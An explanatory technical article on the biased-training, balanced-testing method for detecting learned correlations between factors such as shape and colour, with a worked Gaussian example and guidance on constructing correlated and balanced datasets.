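# Training on biased data and testing on balanced data to tell a model's learned correlations from those in its data

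## The question the method answers

Training on biased data and testing on balanced data is an experimental method in machine learning for finding out whether a model has learned two properties of its data separately or linked them. Researchers train the model on data in which the two properties are correlated, then test it on data in which they are not.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of foot length and body height. Tall people tend to have long feet, but anyone can picture a tall person with small feet, or imagine the feet growing while the rest of the body stays the same. A model that has seen only pictures of real people may compute separate numbers for foot length and height, or it may use a single number for "size" in place of both, because the single number works nearly as well on ordinary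 pictures.

Foot length correlates with height, but how strongly depends on who is in the sample. Asadujjaman, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *Stature estimation from footprint measurements in Bangladeshi adults*, analysed 115 men and 129 women. The footprint length that predicted height best had a correlation coefficient with height of 0.59 among the men, 0.51 among the women and 0.79 in the two groups pooled. The pooled figure is higher because the men were on average taller and had longer feet, so sex acts as a common cause. Among the 389 children in *Pediatric foot anthropometry and its correlation with growth assessment*, boys and girls did not differ significantly in foot length or height, but the coefficient was still 0.65, presumably because older children are taller and have longer feet. A model that learns the correlation from one of these samples will be somewhat wrong about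 the others.

### Factors, datasets and representations

A *factor* is a named property that varies across the data, such as foot length. For a simpler example, suppose each picture shows a single object, either a triangle or a circle, that is either red or blue. The factors are shape and colour.

If most triangles are red and most circles are blue, the dataset contains a *data correlation*, a statistical dependence between two factors. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, distinguish a broad sense of "correlation", which covers any observed relationship, from a narrow one, which means a particular measure such as Pearson's coefficient for linear relationships. The broad sense applies here. Shape s and colour c are correlated whenever their joint probability differs from the product of their separate probabilities:

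p(s, c) ≠ p(s) · p(c)

A *biased training set* is training data in which researchers have deliberately created such a dependence, for instance by making nine in ten triangles red and nine in ten circles blue. In a *balanced test set*, the factors are independent, so the two sides of the formula are equal. If the set has as many triangles as circles and as many red objects as blue, each of the four combinations of shape and color makes up a quarter of the pictures.

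The *support* of a dataset is the set of combinations that have a non-zero probability. The two sets just described have the same support, since red circles are rare in the training data but do occur. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) argues that much real data is like this. For example, yellow bananas outnumber red ones, and a cow on sand is unlikely but possible. If the training set contained no red circles, the balanced set would also test how the model handles a combination absent from its training data, which is harder.

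A trained model has a *learned correlation* between two factors if changing one alters what it encodes or predicts about the other. For example, when a triangle's color changes from red to blue, the model becomes less confident that the object is a triangle.

Dividing the model into two parts helps to locate such a dependence. The *encoder* turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the *representation*. The *readout*, which is usually simple, predicts a factor from those numbers. A *probe* is a readout that a researcher fits afterwards, without changing the encoder, to find out what the representation contains. For example, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted a single linear layer to predict shape, colour or texture from the activations of a frozen image network.

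A *factorised* representation encodes each factor in its own dimension or subspace (a set of directions in the space of internal numbers). "Disentangled" is the older word for the strict case, which Roth and colleagues define as a one-to-one correspondence between factors and single dimensions. Later work is often less strict. For example, *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) gives each factor several dimensions and requires only that they change exactly when that factor changes. Two factors are *entangled* when they share dimensions, as foot length and height do in a single "size" dimension.

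*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions a model needs to represent factors separately and jointly, where the factors carry the information needed to predict what comes next. If factor n has a state space of dₙ dimensions, a factored representation needs the sum of all the (dₙ − 1), whereas a joint one needs the product of all the dₙ, minus 1. For five factors with three dimensions each, that is 10 against 242. For two shapes and two colours, it is 2 against 3. Both representations give the probability of a triangle and the probability of red, and the joint one uses its third number to record how strongly the two are correlated.

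### Why the test data must be balanced

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. More test pictures with the same layout would not have shown which rule the network had learned, because all three give the right answers on them.

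In that experiment the correlation was perfect. When the correlation is weaker, the rules give different answers for some pictures, but ordinary error can hide the difference. Suppose colour correctly predicts shape in 90% of the biased training set. A model that infers shape from colour alone is then right on 90% of pictures drawn like that set, and so is a model that looks at shape but misjudges one picture in ten. On the balanced set, the first model's accuracy drops to 50%, while the second's stays at 90%.

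Examining a model's representation on correlated pictures cannot separate the correlations the model learned from those in the pictures. For example, a perfectly factorised representation might have one dimension for shape. If most triangles are red, a probe can predict colour from that dimension far better than chance, even though the encoder has not mixed the two. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if part of a representation predicts one factor, and that factor is informative about another, then that part is informative about both. They also prove that when two factors are correlated, forcing their subspaces to be independent makes at least one subspace lose information about its own factor. On a balanced set, shape carries no information about colour, so any remaining dependence cannot have come from the test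 pictures.

A low score on the balanced set may only mean that shape is hard to recognise, so the score needs a comparison. The usual comparison is with a *reference model*, which is the same model trained on the same amount of data without the correlation. If the reference model and the biased model both score 80% on the balanced set, the bias has caused no loss in performance that this score can measure.

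Average accuracy can also hide these failures. In the biased set of shapes, blue triangles and red circles make up a tenth of the pictures, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still score 90%. The same happens with real data. CelebA, a dataset of faces, contains very few blond men, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how models trained to recognise blond hair typically use gender as a clue. These models can misclassify most blond men with almost no loss in average accuracy. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists similar problems with image backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical data. Researchers therefore often report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of factor values the model handles worst.

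### What the model may have learned

In the best case, the model treats shape and colour as separate properties. It does about as well as the reference model on the balanced set, and changing an object's colour doesn't change its estimate of the shape.

A model may instead represent both factors in shared dimensions, so that repainting a triangle shifts the model's shape estimate some way towards "circle". This is the "size" solution from the example of feet and height.

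One factor can also crowd out the other. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on pictures in which shape and colour were perfectly correlated, so either could predict the label. After training, a probe could recover colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, an early image network, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than before training. Training favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily each could be recovered from the untrained network.

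An easy feature can crowd out even a more useful one. In a separate experiment with strings of binary digits, the same researchers gave a network an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time and a difficult one that matched it 90% of the time. The network relied on the easy one.

Either tying or crowding out could explain a fall in shape accuracy on the balanced set, which is one reason to fit probes as well as count errors. If a network has dropped shape in favour of colour, measuring only colour will not reveal it. Actual models often show a mix of the two effects, with a factor partly suppressed and partly mixed with another.

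### Whether to want the factors kept apart

Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for wanting a model to represent correlated factors separately. The first is that the data may change. Age and sex both affect foot length and height, so a model trained on a single sex and age bracket should work better on other people if it represents the two measurements separately. The second is that they want to be able to alter one factor by itself, for instance to generate a picture of the same person with longer feet. The third is fairness. If a representation mixes a protected attribute such as sex with another factor, the attribute can influence decisions that should not depend on it.

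The evidence that separation helps in practice is encouraging but uneven. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports that more disentangled representations were associated with fairer predictions across a wide range of models and datasets, though this association does not prove that disentanglement was the cause. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, looked for another claimed benefit, that later tasks would need fewer examples, and did not find it. Roth and colleagues found it using a different training objective, with the largest gains where labelled examples were scarce.

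There can also be good reason to leave a correlation in. The Bangladeshi footprint study was done because investigators want to estimate a suspect's height from a footprint at a crime scene, and a model that didn't use the correlation between the two would be useless to them. Funke and colleagues also note that a correlated factor can improve predictions when the data are noisy. If a smudge hides an object's outline, its redness is a fair reason to guess "triangle", provided that triangles are mostly red where the model is used.

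Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out when such help turns into harm. In their example an outcome Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, of which only C₂ is visible. A further variable X has no effect on Y, but it depends on both causes and so gives indirect evidence about the hidden one:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

All the causes and noise terms are independent and have variance 1. A predictor that uses C₂ alone has a mean squared error of 2. Adding X lowers this to 1.5, because X + C₂ equals the hidden cause plus some noise. If X picks up extra noise of variance v after training, the error of the predictor that uses X rises to 1.5 + v/4, so the predictor that uses C₂ alone is more accurate when v exceeds 2. Whether to use the non-causal variable therefore depends on how it changes after training, which cannot be determined from a single training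 set.

The method detects a learned correlation but does not determine whether that correlation is a fault. Researchers judge this on different grounds. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on "spurious" correlations, a word that in statistics means non-causal, and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 44% of the papers reviewed, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task, that it was socially harmful, or that a human would not have used it. A non-causal correlation can also be useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the brightness of the night and the height of the tide both follow the phase of the moon, so brightness predicts tides reasonably well without causing them. Funke and colleagues acknowledge that their own technique for removing correlations therefore requires someone to know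 beforehand which ones are unwanted.

### Where the method comes from

The method grew out of two lines of research that were largely separate for some years. Until about 2020, work on disentanglement relied mostly on datasets of artificial images, such as dSprites and Shapes3D, whose factors are independent by design. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible without further assumptions about the model and the data, but the standard datasets did not change. There had been a few small experiments with correlated factors before Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models and made such correlations a central question. Researchers working on classifiers, meanwhile, had already been using biased training data. Waterbirds, a benchmark from 2019, tests whether a model recognises land birds and water birds or only the scenery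 behind them, and in 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". Funke and colleagues joined the two lines by proposing accuracy under a changed correlation as a measure of disentanglement, and Hu and Chen still evaluate their models under such shifts. Some work on disentanglement also still relies mainly on independent factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) uses them in its main experiments and reports the correlated versions in an appendix.

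## A worked example that can be calculated by hand

Funke and colleagues introduce their argument with a model so small that its behaviour on any test set follows from a few lines of arithmetic. There are two factors, s₁ and s₂, which could be a person's height and foot length. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and in the training data their correlation is 0.8, about as strong as the Bangladeshi footprint study found for men and women pooled. The model receives a noisy measurement of each factor:

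x₁ = s₁ + n₁

x₂ = s₂ + n₂

The two noise terms are independent of each other and of the factors, and each has variance v. The model predicts each factor as a weighted sum of both measurements, using the weights that minimize the average squared error in training (least squares). Training data are unlimited, so chance does not affect the result.

The paper's text gives v as 0.01, but every percentage in its table matches v = 0.1. With v = 0.01, the results on correlated and balanced data would be almost the same, with the model explaining 99.0% and 98.9% of the variance.

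### Where the learned correlation comes from

The weights are easiest to find using the sum and the difference of the two factors, because the sum is uncorrelated with the difference. After dividing both by √2, the sum has variance 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the difference has variance 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. These are the eigenvalues of the factors' covariance matrix. Noise adds 0.1 to each variance.

Least squares shrinks each measured quantity by the share of its variance that is signal:

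sum: 1.8 / 1.9 = 0.947

difference: 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.667

Converting back to the original factors, the weight on a factor's own measurement is half the sum of these numbers, (0.947 + 0.667) / 2 = 0.81. The weight on the other measurement is half their difference, (0.947 − 0.667) / 2 = 0.14. The prediction matrix is therefore

(0.81, 0.14; 0.14, 0.81)

and the predicted height is 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂.

The 0.14 is the learned correlation. If someone's feet were one standard deviation larger and their height the same, the model's estimate of their height would be 0.14 standard deviations higher. This happens because tall people with small feet are rare in the training data, so a large measured difference between the two factors is quite likely to be noise. The model therefore shrinks the difference more than it shrinks the sum, which pulls the two predictions towards each other. In the training data,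 the predictions have a correlation of 0.85, higher than the 0.80 between the factors. On balanced data, the predictions still have a correlation of 0.34.

### The fall on balanced data

Let a = 0.81 and b = 0.14 be the two weights, and let r be the correlation in the test data. The average squared error for each factor is

(1 − a)² + b² + v(a² + b²) − 2(1 − a)br

Only the last term depends on the test data. Since each factor has variance 1, the share of variance explained is 1 minus this error, or about 87.6% plus 5.4r percentage points. The model explains 91.9% of the variance on data with the training correlation of 0.8 and 87.6% on balanced data. If the correlation is reversed to −0.8, so that tall people tend to have small feet, the model explains 83.3%.

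Not all of the 4.3-point fall is due to the learned correlation. Even an ideal model would do worse on the balanced data, because foot length no longer helps predict height there. In the correlated data it does, just as redness helped identify the smudged triangle.

For comparison, a least-squares reference model trained on balanced data gives each factor's own measurement a weight of 1/1.1 = 0.91 and the other measurement a weight of 0, and it explains 90.9% of the variance. With Gaussian data, no other predictor, linear or not, can beat this on the balanced set. About 1.0 point of the fall is therefore information that no model could have kept, and the other 3.3 points were lost because the model trained on biased data learned the correlation. Of those 3.3, about 2.2 come from putting weight on the wrong measurement and 1.1 from putting too little on the right one.

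### How noise changes the result

For a training correlation ρ, the weight on the other measurement is

b = ρv / ((1 + v)² − ρ²)

With no noise (v = 0), it is zero unless the factors are perfectly correlated, because the model can determine both factors exactly and does not need to infer one from the other. The table gives the results for ρ = 0.8 at several noise levels.

| Noise variance | Weight on the other measurement | Biased model, correlated data | Biased model, balanced data | Reference model, balanced data |
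|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 59.5% | 36.8% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 13.9% | 4.2% | 9.1% |

Although the training data in the first row are as correlated as in the other rows, the method finds nothing. This null result is correct for the model as trained, but it does not prove that the same kind of model would never use the correlation. It would if it were trained on blurrier measurements of the same people. Funke and colleagues accounted for this in their later experiment with handwritten digits by hiding parts of the digits, because the clean images had too little noise to show the effect clearly.

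The fall from correlated to balanced data is largest at intermediate noise, reaching about 23 points when v is near 1.3. Funke and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of correlation strengths, with the largest falls where the training correlation was strong. At v = 10 the fall is smaller because the model has little information and keeps all its predictions close to the average. Judged by relative weights, however, this model is the most entangled in the table. The weight on a factor's own measurement is only 0.09, and the weight on the other measurement is more than three-quarters as large, compared with about a sixth as large at v = 0.1.

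The peak also depends on both measurements being equally noisy. If the noise variances are v₁ and v₂, the weight that the height prediction puts on measured foot length is

ρv₁ / ((1 + v₁)(1 + v₂) − ρ²)

This rises steadily with v₁, the noise in the height measurement, and has no peak. In a similar problem in epidemiology, earlier work had reported that bias does not rise steadily as a confounder is measured less reliably. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* derives the bias without assuming equal reliabilities and concludes that this pattern is an artefact.

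Unequal noise can make the problem much worse than the original example suggests. Suppose height has noise variance 1 and foot length still has 0.1. To predict height, the model then gives measured height a weight of 0.29 and measured foot length a weight of 0.51. It explains 70.5% of the variance in height on correlated data but only 12.7% on balanced data, where the reference model explains 50%. For foot length, the variance explained falls only from 91.3% to 90.2%, so a researcher who tested only this less noisy factor would miss nearly all of the problem.

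*Freeze then Train* (2022) reaches a related conclusion about learned features, which is roughly that ordinary training guarantees good ones only when the factor of interest is less noisy than the factor correlated with it. Statisticians call the underlying effect residual confounding. *Dangers of residual confounding* describes it in data on cognitive ability, socioeconomic background and education, where any two of the three remained positively associated after adjustment for the third. The proposed explanation is that the third variable was measured imperfectly, so adjusting for it left some of its influence in place.

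A ridge penalty can have the same effect as noise. Many models are trained with this penalty, which keeps the weights small by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the error. In the formula for the weights, λ takes the place of v. With noise-free measurements and λ = 0.1, the prediction matrix is again (0.81, 0.14; 0.14, 0.81), and the variance explained falls from 98.6% to 94.3%, the same 4.3 points as before.

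Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study this effect with many features. They prove that linear regression without a penalty learns no spurious correlation on average. They also prove that, with enough training data and under some conditions on the features, the penalty that gives the lowest error on correlated data lies in a range where raising the penalty increases the learned correlation. Anyone who tunes the penalty on a validation set that has the same correlation as the training data is therefore likely to choose one that makes the model learn some of that correlation.

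Their results also show that the first row of the table does not fully carry over to neural networks. Small two-layer networks learned the correlation even when the penalty was close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a simplified network, whose first layer is random and fixed, behaves like linear regression with a built-in penalty, even if the researcher sets none.

### Forcing the codes to be independent

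One might try to remove the learned correlation with a constraint during training. Suppose the encoder computes two codes, z₁ for height and z₂ for foot length, each a weighted sum of the measurements. The readout predicts each factor from its own code alone. The obvious constraint is that the codes share no information.

*Mutual information* measures how much two variables have in common. It is the divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

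I(z₁; z₂) = D[ p(z₁, z₂) ‖ p(z₁)p(z₂) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Setting I(z₁; z₂) = 0 therefore makes the codes independent.

In the example this makes the model much worse. It explains 69.8% of the variance on correlated data and 65.0% on balanced data, and its prediction matrix is

(1.07, −0.46; −0.46, 1.07)

To make the codes independent when the factors are not, the encoder has to subtract part of one measurement from the other. The constraint replaces a learned correlation of 0.14 with one of −0.46, so longer feet now lower the estimate of height. The constraint also amplifies noise, because the encoder must scale the sum and the difference of the measurements to equal variance. This enlarges the difference about 2.5 times as much as the sum, and a third of the difference's variance is noise.

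Even without measurement noise, the best pair of independent codes explains only 80% of the variance on the correlated data, while ordinary least squares recovers both factors perfectly.

This is a case of a general result, Proposition 3.1, which Funke and colleagues prove. If I(s₁; s₂) > 0 and I(z₁; z₂) = 0, then I(zₖ; sₖ) < H(sₖ) for at least one of the two factors, where H(sₖ) is the factor's entropy, the total information needed to specify it. The result also follows from a shorter argument than their proof. If z₁ determined s₁ completely and z₂ determined s₂ completely, then s₁ and s₂ would be independent, because anything calculated from z₁ alone is independent of anything calculated from z₂ alone. But s₁ and s₂ are dependent, since I(s₁; s₂) > 0.

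The proposition is easiest to apply to factors with discrete values, such as shape and colour. In the biased set of triangles and circles described earlier, with equal numbers of each shape, the two factors share 0.53 bits of information. Two codes that fully preserve both factors must share at least that much.

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, prove that codes match their own factors best with no constraint, less well when the codes must be uncorrelated with each other, and worst when each code must be uncorrelated with the other factor. In the example, the last constraint makes x₁ − 0.8x₂ the code for height. This code explains only 24.7% of the variance in height, compared with 69.8% for uncorrelated codes and 91.9% with no constraint. Łazęcka and Szczurek also give a formula for intermediate solutions,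 with a setting that trades independence against accuracy.

### Independence given each factor's value

The remedy that Funke and colleagues propose is to require independence only among cases that have the same value of a factor. *Conditional mutual information* measures what two variables still have in common once a third is known:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = the average, over values of s₁, of D[ p(z₁, z₂ | s₁) ‖ p(z₁ | s₁)p(z₂ | s₁) ]

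In their example, countries that eat more chocolate per head also have more Nobel laureates per head. Wealth explains most of this correlation, so it is much weaker among equally wealthy countries.

For height and foot length, the remedy requires both I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0. The following calculation shows why this works. Write the codes as

z₁ = x₁ + αx₂

z₂ = x₂ + βx₁

and consider people of exactly the same height. Their measured heights differ only through noise, with variance 0.1. Their true foot lengths still vary, with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so their measured foot lengths have variance 0.46. Within this group the two measurements are independent, and the codes are uncorrelated only if

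0.46α + 0.1β = 0

People with the same foot length give the mirror image of this equation:

0.1α + 0.46β = 0

The only solution to both equations is α = β = 0, so each code contains only its own measurement. Either equation alone has other solutions, which is why the remedy conditions on both factors. The codes are still correlated across the whole training set, as they should be, because tall people in it have longer feet.

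The best readout then multiplies each measurement by 0.91, and the model explains 90.9% of the variance on correlated, balanced and anti-correlated data alike. (The paper's table shows the identity matrix for this model, but weights of exactly 1 would give 90.0%.) The weights of 0.91 are the same as the reference model's, though they were obtained from biased data. Ordinary least squares does 1.0 point better on correlated data, so the remedy makes predictions less accurate if the correlation can be relied on to stay the same.

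Outside such simple cases the constraint has no exact solution, so Funke and colleagues approximate it by shuffling. They take training examples that share a value of one factor, swap the codes for the other factors between them, and train a second network to tell the swapped combinations from the real ones. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. The method requires labels and works only for factors with discrete values, and the computation it needs grows with the number of factors and values.

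Conditional independence can fail too. Hu and Chen consider factors whose values contain hidden sub-kinds. "Walking", for instance, includes both strolling and walking briskly, and one user may stroll more than another. The kind of walk then still predicts the user among examples labelled "walking". They extend Proposition 3.1 to prove that making the codes independent given only the label "walking" destroys information about the kind of walk, the user or both.

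Hu and Chen tested this on artificial data with four factors, two of which had hidden sub-kinds. On a balanced test set, a model trained the ordinary way predicted the fourth factor, which had no sub-kinds, with 99.8% accuracy. Conditioning on the labels reduced that to 50.7%, because the factor was correlated with the hidden sub-kinds of the others. Conditioning on the true sub-kinds instead gave 100% accuracy on this factor. On the first factor, which had sub-kinds, it gave 96.6%, compared with 75.7% under ordinary training.

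## Building the biased training set and the balanced test set

In the Gaussian example, two formulas that differed in a single number defined the training and test data. With pictures, sounds or text, researchers have to build the two sets and can easily change something besides the correlation.

### Where the data come from

The most flexible source of data is a generator, a program that draws a picture from a list of factor values. dSprites is a collection of generated pictures of white shapes on a black background. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) report in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* that it has 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis, with one picture for each of the 737,280 combinations. Shapes3D shows a coloured object in a coloured room, and MPI3D shows a robot arm, with one version made of real photographs. Researchers can sample any joint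 distribution of the factors from collections like these, and can change one factor while keeping the rest of the picture the same.

The dSprites pictures are simple, though, and like Funke and colleagues' clean digits, they may contain too little noise for the effect to show. Some labels are also ambiguous. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no model could recover its orientation label. Scimeca and colleagues merged such duplicates before using the dataset. Because each combination has only one picture, a test set drawn from dSprites will include training pictures unless researchers set some aside beforehand.

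Researchers can also select examples from labeled natural data. Funke and colleagues picked faces from CelebA so that being male and smiling had a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) does the same with text, keeping positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that don't. This gives 4,038 training examples, with 4,279 counter-examples for testing.

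Natural data are realistic, but the rarest combination limits the size of a balanced subsample. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the group sizes of ten datasets. The Waterbirds training set has about 4,800 images, but only 56 show a water bird on land, so a subsample with four equal groups could have at most 224 images.

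Natural images also vary in ways that nobody has labelled. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on faces in which age, sex and ethnicity were perfectly correlated. The networks classified these faces correctly, but none of the three factors fully explained their accuracy, so they probably also used another, unlabelled feature.

A compromise is to combine real parts into artificial scenes. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, made their own version of Waterbirds by placing gulls and warblers on photographs of water and land. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid textures over images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Composites allow any combination of parts and keep some natural detail. But pasting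 may leave visible traces, and the added factor may be easier to detect than in a real photograph. Park and colleagues therefore repeated their main comparisons with fainter and stronger textures.

Funke and colleagues chose a composite for a different reason. They wanted both factors to be of the same type, so their pictures show two handwritten digits side by side. If the factors were shape and colour, a difference between the two results might only mean that colour is easier to detect.

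### The form and strength of the correlation

When two binary factors are each evenly split, the correlation r between them determines their joint distribution. Each of the two common combinations makes up (1 + r)/4 of the data, and each of the two rare ones (1 − r)/4. With r = 0.8, the shares are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, as in the earlier dataset where nine in ten triangles were red and nine in ten circles were blue.

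If the factors are not evenly split, and their two values have frequencies p and 1 − p for one factor and q and 1 − q for the other, the share of the first combination is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The share of pictures with both properties cannot exceed p or q, the shares with each property, and this limits the correlation r. For example, if 30% of the pictures have one property and 50% have the other, r cannot be higher than about 0.65.

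When factors have more than two categories, researchers often set a match probability instead. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the texture matches the object's class with probability p and otherwise matches one of the other classes at random. The factors are independent when p = 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The Spurious-Motif benchmark, which *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) uses, has three graph categories. The match probability is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 in its training sets and 1/3 in its test set.

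The same p can therefore mean very different strengths. Park and colleagues convert it into mutual information:

I = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

At p = 0.5 this is 0 bits for two classes and 0.74 bits for ten.

Dharmasiri and colleagues define the bias level as the ratio P(a | y)/P(a) for the class y and attribute a that give the highest value. For two evenly split binary factors, it equals 1 + r, where r is their correlation coefficient. For uneven factors, it also depends on how common the attribute is. Waterbirds has a bias level of 3.67 and UrbanCars, a set of cars on urban and country backgrounds, has 1.90, even though their correlation coefficients are almost the same, at about 0.87 and 0.90. The bias level is higher for Waterbirds because water backgrounds are scarce.

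For factors with ordered values, Träuble and colleagues sample pairs from

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

The most likely pairs lie on the line c₁ = αc₂, and σ sets how widely the other pairs spread around it. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. Träuble and colleagues use values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, measured relative to the factors' ranges, and infinity for the uncorrelated case.

The paper gives the slope α as c₂'s maximum divided by c₁'s, which appears to be inverted. Shapes3D has 8 object sizes, numbered 0 to 7, and 15 viewing angles, numbered 0 to 14. If c₁ is size and c₂ is angle, a line from corner to corner needs a slope of 7/14, or 0.5. With the printed slope of 2, the line would reach the largest size a quarter of the way through the angles. Roth and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling both factors to run from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. They replace z with 1 − z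 to get a negative correlation.

The values of σ are hard to interpret by themselves, so the table converts them to ordinary correlation coefficients for factors that vary continuously between 0 and 1. The coefficients are somewhat higher on a coarse grid.

| σ | Correlation coefficient | Frequency of an extreme value, relative to a middle value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
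| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1 |

By this measure, σ = 0.7 is a weak correlation. The last column shows a side effect of the formula, which draws values at the ends of a range less often because they have likely partners on only one side. A training set with σ = 0.2 therefore contains fewer very small and very large objects than one with σ = ∞, in addition to containing a correlation.

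The formula also assumes that the values have an order. Träuble and colleagues correlate object colour with size or viewing angle in two of their five dataset variants, but the order of the colours is arbitrary.

### Rare combinations and absent ones

If r = 1, every triangle is red and every circle is blue. More than one rule then fits every training picture, as with Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons, so a model that classifies by colour has made no mistake. This experiment shows which factor the model uses when either would work.

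Scimeca and colleagues designed their experiments to measure this preference. They give every factor the same number of values, L, and correlate the factors perfectly in training. They then test the model on all combinations and score the same predictions against each factor in turn. A model that uses only colour scores 100% against colour and 1/L against any other factor. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends the same procedure, but tests only on the combinations that were missing from training. With two factors, colour and shape, this lowers the baseline for shape from chance to zero, because a model that uses only colour would get every shape wrong.

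Even a few exceptions in the training data give the model evidence against the colour rule. If a blue triangle is labelled "triangle", the model must use something other than that rule to fit all the data perfectly. Scimeca and colleagues express this in terms of the set of models that fit a dataset without error. These models must fit every combination of features in the dataset, so adding a combination can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A model that still goes by colour has failed to learn from the exceptions in its training data.

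Removing all the counterexamples from a training set can lower accuracy more than making them rare does. Park and colleagues fitted probes to ten fixed image representations, using textured digits, and tested them on digits whose texture belonged to another class. Average accuracy was 59% when texture and digit were independent in training, 38% when they matched with probability 0.75, and 0.5% when they always matched. A researcher who trained only on perfectly correlated data would learn little about the effect of weaker correlations.

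It is not always obvious which case a dataset belongs to. Träuble and colleagues' formula gives every pair a nonzero probability, but at σ = 0.2 a pair farthest from the line, such as the largest object at the smallest angle, has about four millionths of the weight of a pair on the line. The model will hardly ever see such a pair, and Träuble and colleagues treat its probability as zero.

### More than two factors

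Real data usually contain several correlations at once. Roth and colleagues correlate one, two or three separate pairs of factors, or correlate one factor with all the others. dSprites has only five factors, too few for three separate pairs.

Each added correlation makes the rarest combinations much rarer. In UrbanCars, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object placed near the car. With only one of these correlations, the smallest group has 200 of the 8,000 images. With both, the smallest group, in which neither the background nor the object matches the car type, has 10.

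When two features both depend on a third, they also become correlated with each other, even if nobody set that correlation. Suppose colour and position each have a correlation of 0.8 with shape and are otherwise unrelated. Each matches shape 90% of the time, so they match each other 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, which is a correlation of 0.64. A test set that balances shape with colour and shape with position may still leave colour and position correlated, so researchers should make all three jointly independent.

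Researchers who generate their own data know what causes the correlations in it because they put those causes there, but in natural data a cause may be hidden. For example, if one hospital treats most of the women and most of the pneumonia patients in a dataset, balancing sex against pneumonia will not necessarily remove the link between pneumonia and that hospital's scanner.

### Dataset size, the control run and repeated runs

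The biased training set and the reference model's training set should be the same size, because the effect of a small dataset can be mistaken for that of a strong bias. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results for coloured handwritten digits, with the link between colour and label changed in the test data. Ordinary training reached 69% accuracy with 500 training examples and 90% with 2,000, while a model given the digits in grey reached 82% and 93%. The loss due to colour shrank from 13 points to 3, though the correlation in the training data was the same.

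Average accuracy may not show this. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained on random subsets of Waterbirds. With a 40% subset instead of a 60% subset, average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.6%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 67.3% to 58.2%. They kept the number of training steps the same, so shorter training cannot be the reason.

The control run's training set should also contain each factor value as often as the biased set does. If 30% of the biased set are triangles, 30% of the control set should be triangles. With Träuble and colleagues' formula, the two factors should be sampled independently of each other, each with the frequencies it has at σ = 0.2 rather than the uniform frequencies at σ = ∞.

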